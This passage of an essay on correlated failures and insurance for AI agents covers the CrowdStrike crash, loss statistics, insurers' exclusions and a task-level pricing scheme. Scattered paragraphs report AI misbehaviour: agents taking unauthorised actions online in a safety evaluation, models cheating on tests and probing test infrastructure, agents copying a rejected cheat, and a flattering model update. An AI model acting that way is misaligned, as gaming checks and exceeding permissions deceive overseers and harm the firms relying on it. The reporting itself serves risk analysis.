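One part of the software expected 21 values for a certain kind of check, but another part supplied only 20. The mismatch had done no harm since February because no earlier file had used the 21st value. The new file did, so the software tried to read memory it should not have accessed, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's automatic checker had passed the file because it was also designed for 21 values. The defect went unnoticed for five months until an ordinary change activated it, as Knight's Power Peg defect had for seven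 years.

CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file at 05:27, 78 minutes after releasing it. Microsoft estimated that it had by then disabled about 8.5 million computers. These were less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet downloaded it, but most of the others crashed each time they restarted and so could not receive a correction. Technicians had to delete the file machine by machine, often by hand. About 97% of the affected systems were working again by 25 July.

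Parametrix, which insures against cloud outages, estimated that the crash cost US Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft $5.4 billion in direct losses, of which 10% to 20% was insured. CyberCube, which sells risk models to insurers, estimated insured losses worldwide at $400 million to $1.5 billion. Both firms modeled their figures within days of the crash rather than adding up audited losses, and both earn money from concern about such events. If Parametrix is right, the average loss was at least $635 per computer, because its total leaves out every smaller company and most foreign ones.

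Losses varied widely among customers hit by the same file. Parametrix estimated that about a quarter of the Fortune 500 suffered disruption, which implies an average loss of about $44 million each. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its loss at about $500 million, while rival airlines recovered faster. CrowdStrike disputes how much of Delta's loss it caused. The size of each customer's loss depends heavily on how quickly it can work without the supplier.

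### Releasing an update to a few machines first

Before the crash, CrowdStrike released new software versions in stages and let customers stay a version or two behind. It sent small threat-detection files to everyone at once because customers wanted quick protection against new attacks. After the crash, the company began sending those files to test groups first and then to progressively wider groups, and let customers choose when to receive them.

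If CrowdStrike had sent the faulty file to 1% of the machines and waited two hours, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. If losses scaled with the number of crashes, the Fortune 500 would have lost about $54 million. The wait has to be longer than the time it takes to detect the fault. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of machines, then 10%, then all of them, at ten-minute intervals, it would have reached every machine 20 minutes after release, almost an hour before the company withdrew it.

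A staged release also works only if the flaw shows up in the first group. A crashed computer stops reporting to CrowdStrike, so this kind of failure is easy to spot. OpenAI's trial of its flattering update did not reveal the flaw, and neither did Knight Capital's server-by-server installation, which finished before the trading scheme opened. Waiting also leaves 99% of customers without protection against a new attack.

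Engineers cannot try a change on 1% of some shared systems before applying it to the rest. American air travel came to a halt on 13 November 2026, and Malackowski (2026), in *Viewpoint*, writes that routine work on the Federal Aviation Administration's telecommunications network appears to have contributed. When every airport depends on a single network, engineers can test a change safely only if they have built a separate copy of the network.

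### What loss records reveal about tails

The evidence that large losses in general have heavy tails is fairly strong. In *The Modelling of Operational Risk*, Moscadelli (2004) studied about 47,000 losses that 89 banks reported from causes such as fraud, system failures and processing errors. In six of eight lines of business, the fitted tail was so heavy that its theoretical average was infinite. Pooling banks of very different sizes may explain part of this result, and one year of data is weak evidence about the rarest losses.

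Studies of data breaches have found that a few events dominate, but they differ on which distribution best describes breach sizes. Maillart and Sornette (2010), in *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks*, found that the number of people whose data a breach exposes follows a power law with an exponent of about 0.7, so breaches ten times as large are only about one-fifth as common. Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and Heavy Tails*, found that ten years of US breaches fit a log-normal distribution well. The tail of a log-normal distribution eventually falls faster than that of any power law. They also found no increase in the size or frequency of breaches over the decade.

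The number of people affected by an incident doesn't measure its financial cost. Using cost figures available for some events, Romanosky (2016) found in *Examining the Costs and Causes of Cyber Incidents* that a typical incident cost a company less than $200,000. The average data breach cost nearly $6 million, about 35 times the median, because a few breaches cost far more than the rest.

None of these studies isolates the effect of shared flaws, and their heavy tails may only reflect differences in the victims' size. The CrowdStrike crash shows that one flaw can cause thousands of losses in one morning, but one event isn't enough to estimate how often this happens or how much worse it could be. The faulty file did not copy itself, so the damage was limited to what CrowdStrike's customers stood to lose. The NotPetya malware of 2017 did spread from computer to computer, and the White House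 put its cost at about $10 billion.

*The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, by Romanosky and Celine Robinson, published by the research organisation RAND in September 2026, is the most careful count for AI so far. It examined 713 public incidents involving generative AI and 249 lawsuits (Hinton, 2026, *RAND Read The Filings*). Misinformation and deepfakes made up 599 of the incidents (84%), and 150 of the lawsuits (60%) accused developers of infringing intellectual property or training their models improperly. The other 114 incidents and 99 lawsuits covered everything else. Sellers (2026) points out in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* that companies that only use AI barely appear in either set.

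These records count events without giving the loss from each, so nobody can use them to tell whether the distribution of losses has a heavy tail. The entries are also not independent. In a round-up covering November 2025 to January 2026, the AI Incident Database gives separate numbers to at least five scams that used Elon Musk's name or image. A reader who treated the entries as unrelated would overestimate how much information the database contains.

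### Losses that nobody counts

Counts of AI incidents vary by source. *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (Risk & Insurance, 2026) cites a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re that found more than 700 US lawsuits related to generative AI between 2020 and 2025, nearly three times the number in RAND's database. The OECD's monitor has about 16,358 entries drawn from news articles, but these include hazards as well as harm that has happened. One entry, for example, concerns economists' warnings about job losses.

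Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology counted 179 AI incidents in 2023, 307 in 2024 and 453 in 2025. Some of that rise must come from wider use of AI and closer attention from journalists. The OECD reports that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but other AI news has grown too, so the falling share doesn't show how much of the rise is due to these causes.

Insurers' records miss losses for a different reason. Allianz reports that AI would not be among its 20 largest sources of claims, but that staff file most AI-related losses under cyber attacks, directors' liability or product liability, and most insurers cannot identify them afterwards. *AI Risk*, an Allianz report, describes a large grey area in which AI probably played a part but nobody can prove it. Allianz sells insurance against these risks, so it has some interest in people believing that the known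 losses are only a beginning. Its account of how claims are filed is still believable, because an adjuster has no reason to ask which model a customer's software used.

A loss spread thinly over many firms would be especially easy to miss. If a flaw in a popular model cost 10,000 firms $2,000 each, the total would be $20 million, but few of the firms would make a claim, call a lawyer or interest a reporter, because each would see only an ordinary bad week. Only the model's developer could connect the losses, and much of what the public knows about agents' misbehaviour already depends on developers' willingness to disclose it. *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (Ortutay, 2026) lists a series of such announcements between July and October 2026. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) reports an exception, a UK safety evaluation in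 which agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models took unauthorised actions online.

Under-reporting is a weaker explanation for the absence of one huge, sudden loss at a single company. Knight Capital could not have hidden its 45 minutes of losses, and a listed firm that lost hundreds of millions of dollars to its agents would have to tell its shareholders. The short record matters more, because agents have handled much real business only since about 2025. If losses of this kind occurred at random at a steady rate, two years without one would be compatible with a rate of up to 1.5 a year at 95% confidence. At that rate, the chance of no losses in two years is e⁻³, or about 5%. The rate is probably not steady, since firms give agents more to do every month, so the quiet period is even weaker evidence about 2027.

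A short record can contain some losses and still miss the rare, very large ones. In the earlier refund example with the growing flaw, one loss in a thousand exceeded $4 million. A firm with 50 losses from such a flaw on record would have a 95% chance of never having seen one that large.

### Repairing a shared model for everyone

Sharing a model can also shorten the time its flaws last. Suppose 100 firms each write their own refund software, each program develops one flaw a year, and each flaw costs its firm $10,000 a day. If firms take an average of 20 days to notice a flaw, each firm loses $200,000 a year, and together they lose $20 million.

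Now suppose that all 100 firms use one model, which also develops one flaw a year. The flaw costs them a total of $1 million a day, but only one firm has to notice it. If each firm takes an average of 20 days to notice, independently and with the same chance each day, the first report arrives after an average of 20/100 = 0.2 days, or about five hours. If the provider then takes three days to correct the model, the total loss averages 3.2 days × $1 million = $3.2 million, or $32,000 per firm. Every firm is better off on average, but the $3.2 million is lost in a single event.

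The advantage disappears if the firms do not notice the flaw independently. They might all rely on the same automated check, or each might see only a few odd cases that look like chance. If detection took 20 days for all of them, the shared flaw would cost 23 days × $1 million = $23 million, slightly more than the separate flaws would, and the losses would come all at once. The case for sharing a model therefore depends heavily on customers checking its work in different ways and on someone collecting their reports.

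OpenAI replaced the flattering version of GPT-4o for all its users within about four days of completing its release, and users didn't have to do anything. But customers who run an open-weight model on their own computers have to install a new version themselves. In Gray Swan's tests, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, in 4.1%, which suggests that a new version can remove much of a fault.

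Smaller repairs, such as changing a model's instructions, are less dependable. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an attempt to stop 22 models from cheating on 23 security tasks this way. The strictest instructions listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure. They cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% overall, but it rose in four models, and some of the remaining cheating moved from searching the web to probing the test's own infrastructure. Sending the same instructions to all customers would therefore have helped most of them but made matters worse for users of those four models. Each combination of model, task and instructions was run only once, so the results for individual models are rough.

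When agents keep a record of earlier work, a fault may survive in that record after the model is corrected. In Vaid's experiments, most agents copied a teammate's cheat even when it was labeled as rejected, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down. Someone has to delete the bad example from the shared record as well as correct the agent that produced it. Repairing a model also does not undo what its agents have already done, such as paying refunds or deleting files, just as CrowdStrike's withdrawal of its file did not restart the crashed computers.

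A repair also reaches everyone and can introduce a new flaw. Releasing it gradually guards against that but prolongs the old fault. In the example with 100 firms, spreading the correction evenly over a week would cost about $3.5 million more, exceeding the original $3.2 million. Going back to a version that has run safely for months avoids most of this trade-off, provided the supplier has kept that version and customers' systems still work with it.

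## How insurers treat losses that could strike many clients at once

Insurers depend on the same averaging that made the retailer's refund losses look predictable. An insurer collects a modest payment from each of many clients and pays the few who suffer a loss, which works only if most clients don't claim at once. Insurers therefore have to judge whether one flaw could hit thousands of firms together. The losses they exclude, cap or charge extra for are evidence of how they judge that risk.

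Insurers and brokers earn more when firms worry about gaps in their cover, so their judgment is not neutral. They also have almost no claims caused by AI agents to learn from. Still, an insurer that refuses to cover something gives up income, so a refusal is better evidence than a warning.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* lists six conditions that a risk should meet before private insurers can cover it. Losses should happen by chance, insurers should be able to estimate how likely and how large they are, and one client's loss should be independent of another's. The largest possible loss should have a limit, the price should suit both sides, and clients should not cause losses on purpose. The paper examines 55 AI threats and identifies a failure at a foundation model supplier as the clearest new problem, because it could cause losses for the clients of many insurers at once.

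### One large loss or thousands of smaller ones

Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon made the same distinction in remarks to the Financial Times that the paper cites. He said insurers may be able to absorb a very large AI loss at one client but cannot readily price a mistake by an AI provider that creates "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk" across many clients.

Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 firms a policy that pays up to $1 million, and each firm has a 1% chance of a full claim in any year. As with the retailer's refund errors, independent claims would rarely total much more than the expected $100 million. But if a faulty update to a widely used model causes full claims at a tenth of the firms, the insurer owes $1 billion, because the policies limit the size of each claim but not the number of claims.

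Aon returned to the subject in November 2026, warning that growing reliance on AI could expose insurers to systemic risks through failures at major technology providers (reported in Visavadia, 2026, *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses*). Kalinich is also one of the many co-authors of *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which makes a similar argument, so these three statements are not independent.

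### Several suppliers, one weakness

On 23 November 2026, Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published a joint report, *The AI Resilience Challenge*. According to the university's announcement, *AI Resilience* (2026), the report's main finding is that AI systems that seem independent can share weaknesses, so failures could spread across businesses and whole industries.

The report described in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026) distinguishes two ways losses could strike many clients at once. One is concentration, when many firms depend on the same provider, model or infrastructure and a single disruption reaches them all. The other is correlation, when separate systems make similar mistakes because they share training data, design or ways of deciding. Correlated mistakes can happen without any supplier failing, so adding another supplier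 may not help.

Correlated errors are also harder to detect than a service breakdown, which the provider knows about within minutes. According to Netzwoche's *HSG und Zurich warnen vor schwer erkennbaren KI-Risiken* (2026), the links between such errors may become visible only when complaints, claims and lawsuits pile up at different companies. If a hundred insurers' and banks' models all undervalue the same kind of house, nobody is responsible for noticing, and the error could go undetected for years.

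Researchers have sorted AI risks into four zones, according to how well people understand a risk and how far the losses could spread. The first zone holds limited losses with clear causes, which existing policies can in principle cover. The second holds losses with a clear cause that reach many companies, and the CrowdStrike crash seems to fit here. The third holds errors that nobody can easily explain or assign to a responsible party. The fourth holds systemic losses whose size and causes can hardly be known in advance.

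The report is based on 50 interviews conducted between July and September 2026, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) notes that the study did not measure how often systemic AI failures happen or what they cost. The report's findings are informed opinion, mostly from one insurer, but the opinion on correlation agrees with the experiments that found shared errors among models from different companies.

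Not every large insurer shares the concern. Chubb's *Risk Management* page describes AI as multiplying existing risks, such as cyber attacks and crime, without creating entirely new categories of claim. Both views could be right, because a familiar kind of claim becomes a new problem for an insurer if thousands of clients make it in the same week. In December 2025 analysts at Evercore ISI ranked Chubb and Zurich among the five insurers most exposed to AI, so exposure alone doesn't explain their different views.

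### What the exclusions reveal

Since late 2025 some US insurers have moved to exclude AI-related losses from their policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording that many insurers use, produced optional clauses that exclude losses "arising out of generative artificial intelligence" from general liability insurance. The insurer W. R. Berkley filed its own exclusion. Other insurers' exclusions apply to several types of policy.

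These clauses are too broad to show what insurers think of correlated errors. An insurer that feared only a common failure could exclude only that. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends this narrower exclusion, advising insurers to cover agents' errors explicitly but exclude losses from a failure at the provider of the underlying model. Verisk's wording also excludes a single client's loss from a single bad answer. Insurers might want that because they cannot estimate the risk, or because they expect expensive copyright lawsuits, and neither reason has much to do with errors that happen together.

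Older policies reveal even less about insurers' beliefs, because most don't mention AI. A court could still decide that they cover losses AI causes, which insurers call silent cover. Insurers learned the danger from the NotPetya malware in 2017, when clients claimed for cyber damage under policies that weren't written with cyber attacks in mind. The insurance market Lloyd's of London later required its members to state whether property policies covered such damage. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents is now silent. If that is right, many insurers have covered failures that could hit many clients at once without charging for it, and the lack of a surcharge doesn't mean they think the risk is small.

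Allen (2026) argues in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that exclusions could also hold back the use of AI, and calls for policies to build up an AI insurance market in the United States.

### Cover that firms can buy

Insurers have retreated only partly. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026) reports that insurers including QBE, MSIG and Beazley are reviewing their cyber policies, partly to settle whether an autonomous agent counts as an attacker. According to Cueto, the insurers were mostly clarifying how existing wording applies to AI, not adding exclusions.

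Other companies sell policies specifically for AI. Since 2018, the German reinsurer Munich Re has covered model drift, the loss of accuracy that occurs when the world moves away from a model's training data. Armilla, which works with Lloyd's insurers, emphasises false answers and wider liability. Coalition covers deepfakes, and Tokio Marine Kiln and CFC focus on intellectual property and technology errors. These descriptions come from *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, which classifies insurers' public statements, not their contracts. The paper treats its count of covered risks as an upper bound because insurers can advertise more coverage than their contracts provide.

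Coverage limits matter as much as which risks a policy covers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* sets a target of billions of dollars of cover for a single large company by 2030, with several insurers each covering a layer of the loss. It says the industry can reach that target only by working together. Cover today is evidently far smaller.

Insurers that sell these policies are willing to take on the risk of individual AI failures, but they don't necessarily consider the failures independent. An insurer with few AI clients can accept correlated risks because the total is small. With drift cover, which pays out when a model's performance declines, the correlation depends on the clients. If each client has built its own model for its own factory, a decline in one is little evidence that another will decline. But if a hundred clients buy cover for house-price models, a turn in the market could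 make all of them claim. Zillow and Opendoor both lost their own money when the housing market turned.

### Pricing an agent one task at a time

Xu and colleagues propose a way to price the ordinary part of the risk. They argue that an insurer can't set one price for a model, because a mistake that is harmless in a test system can cause a large loss at a bank. Their unit of pricing is one task that an agent carries out for one customer, together with the trace, the log of everything the agent did. The agent must also have a defined role, with a fixed type of task and limited permissions, because otherwise the insurer has no comparable past tasks from which to estimate a price.

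Fixed rules convert the trace of an agent's actions into an expected loss. Each action gets a score that depends mostly on whether it can be undone, so reading a file scores zero however uncertain the agent was. The score also rises with the number of records affected and with the strength of the log as evidence that the agent caused the damage. The trace's overall score is 60% the average score of all actions and 40% the average score of the riskiest fifth. A formula converts this into a probability of loss, which the insurer multiplies by the amount at stake.

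In one example, an agent repairs some code and then changes a live database without a trial run. The database change is nearly irreversible and accounts for most of the score. Xu and colleagues estimate a 22.1% chance of losing $29,200, an expected loss of $6,453. They add 5% for general costs, 30% of the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, and a $50 fee, which gives a premium of $12,324. A customer would have no good reason to pay that to protect $29,200 when an engineer could review the change first for about $80.

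The example also shows how easily such prices change. Xu and colleagues counted only the riskiest action in the 40% part, but a fifth of ten actions is two. With two, the estimated chance falls to about 13%, below the 15% at which their system would have raised an alarm before the database change.

The largest reported gain came from reviews, in which an agent is stopped for a check. A test on 1,000 real traces from agents fixing software compared rules for when to stop. Stopping every dangerous type of action meant checking 25.7% of tasks and left an average loss of $5,018 in the worst 5% of cases. Stopping only when the expected saving exceeded the cost of the check meant checking 18.8% of tasks and left an average loss of $3,069. That is 72% less than with no checks, which implies a loss of about $11,000 without them.

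This test used real agent actions but hypothetical losses. The same scoring rules chose which tasks to check and set the loss from each task, so the checks were almost certain to catch the largest losses. A fairer test is whether the score predicts real failures. On 5,000 traces, it ranked a failed task as riskier than a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is useful but modest, and cutting real losses by 72% would require much better prediction or many more checks.

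| Input | Basis |
|---|---|
| What the agents did | Measured, from logs of coding tasks |
| Types of loss | Checked against 10,037 public cyber incidents |
| Cost of a human check | Wage statistics and assumed minutes |
| Size of a loss | Assumed, guided by 31 public cases such as Knight Capital |
| Customer's assets at risk | Assumed, averaging $2,000 to $250,000 by type of customer |
| Share of a loss that a check prevents | Assumed |
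| Chance and cost of a common failure | Assumed, at 1% and $50,000 per customer |

An expert reviewer accepted 295 of 300 labels from the rules unchanged, which shows that the rules are reasonable but not that the dollar amounts are right. Xu and colleagues say that nobody has claims data for AI agents and that their figures are not insurance rates.

### A common failure as a separate layer

Even if an insurer prices each task accurately, it can't average out the loss from a bad model update that reaches every customer by adding more customers. Xu and colleagues prove that if an insurer holds less money per customer than customers lose on average in a shared failure, its chance of ruin is at least the chance of that failure, however many customers it has. They therefore treat the shared failure as a separate layer of risk.

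Their illustration assumes a 1% chance each year of a failure that costs every customer $50,000. For 100,000 customers, that adds 0.01 × $50,000 × 100,000 = $50 million to expected claims, and for 10 million customers it adds $5 billion. These are averages over many years. In the year of the failure, the bill is a hundred times larger:

| Customers | Average cost per year | Cost if the failure happens | Compared with the 2025 cyber insurance market |
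|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $50 million | $5 billion | About a third |
| 1 million | $500 million | $50 billion | More than 3 times |
| 10 million | $5 billion | $500 billion | About 33 times |

The last column uses Munich Re's estimate, which Rooprai and Saini cite, that the global cyber insurance market was worth nearly $15 billion in 2025. An insurer with 10 million customers that charged exactly the average cost would need a century to collect enough premiums to cover one failure. It would have about a 10% chance of a failure in its first ten years, when it would have collected at most $50 billion.

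The $50,000 per customer is probably too high for the largest group. The CrowdStrike crash disabled nearly as many computers as that group has customers, and its estimated cost to large US companies was about a hundredth of the $500 billion in the table. Including smaller and foreign firms would raise that figure, but not a hundredfold. But the crash only stopped computers from working, and agents that move money or delete records could do more damage per customer before anyone stopped them.

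### Who could carry the common loss

Insurers can cap what they pay for any one event. A cap limits an insurer's exposure as soon as it is in the contract, even if nobody knows how likely a failure is. But clients bear any loss above the cap. If a failure cost a million clients $50,000 each and the insurer's cap was $1 billion, each client would get $1,000. The insurer and its clients must also agree on what counts as one event. That is simple for a faulty update with a release time, but much harder for the correlation that Zurich describes, where similar mistakes appear at unconnected firms over several months.

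Catastrophe models, which insurers use to estimate losses from hurricanes and earthquakes, could help them set the caps and prices. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes that reinsurers and modelling firms build such models for AI, with scenarios for failures at a single provider and for groups of agents that interact badly. The objection is that there have been many hurricanes to fit a model to, but no large common failure of AI agents. The length of task that agents can complete alone also doubles roughly every four months, so a model fitted to this year's agents could be obsolete before an insurer had used it for a full year.

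However, an insurer could do part of this work without a forecast, by asking each client which foundation models it relies on and adding up the policy limits for each model. If 4,000 of the 10,000 clients in the earlier example relied on one provider, the insurer would know that a failure there could cost it up to $4 billion. This is probably the cheapest useful step on the list. Zurich similarly advises its clients to map their AI dependencies beyond their direct suppliers.

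*Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that the developers of leading models form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. They know more about their models' faults than any outside insurer does, and each would have a reason to press the others to be careful. But there are few developers to share a loss. Suppose three developers each have a 1% chance a year of causing a $50 billion loss. Joining a mutual would change each one's risk from a 1% chance of owing $50 billion to about a 3% chance of owing nearly $17 billion, which is easier to survive but still enormous. US nuclear operators share the cost of a major accident in a similar way, but they have more than ninety reactors to spread it over. The developers would also have to reveal their models' faults to their closest competitors, and the mutual would lose the most if a weakness common to all their models caused several failures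 at once.

Catastrophe bonds would bring in more money to cover such losses. Investors receive interest and lose some or all of their capital if a specified disaster happens. They like these bonds partly because earthquakes have little to do with share prices. A major AI failure would probably push down the shares of AI companies, which many of the same investors own, so they would want a higher return for covering one.

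Only governments have enough money to cover the largest losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* compares the situation with terrorism insurance, which collapsed after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and left building projects and airlines without cover. The United States responded in 2002 by promising to share insurers' losses from future attacks. The paper estimates that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of economic output if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew. Zurich cites terrorism and natural catastrophe schemes as examples of public-private solutions. Its *How do we navigate a safe AI transformation* distinguishes risks that private insurers can absorb from those that need public partnership and those that remain beyond commercial insurance.

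The case against a public guarantee is that it gives providers less reason to prevent failures. Xu and colleagues point out that a provider with full insurance and no liability would spend as little as possible on safety. They propose that private insurers cover ordinary errors, a public or pooled scheme cover failures that hit many clients at once, and providers keep part of the liability. That division seems sensible because private insurers would price only the risks they may be able to measure.

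To charge a fair fee for guaranteeing these losses, the government would need to estimate the chance of a common failure, which private insurers could not do. If it assumed 0.1% a year and the true chance was 1%, the fees would cover a tenth of the expected cost and taxpayers would pay the rest.
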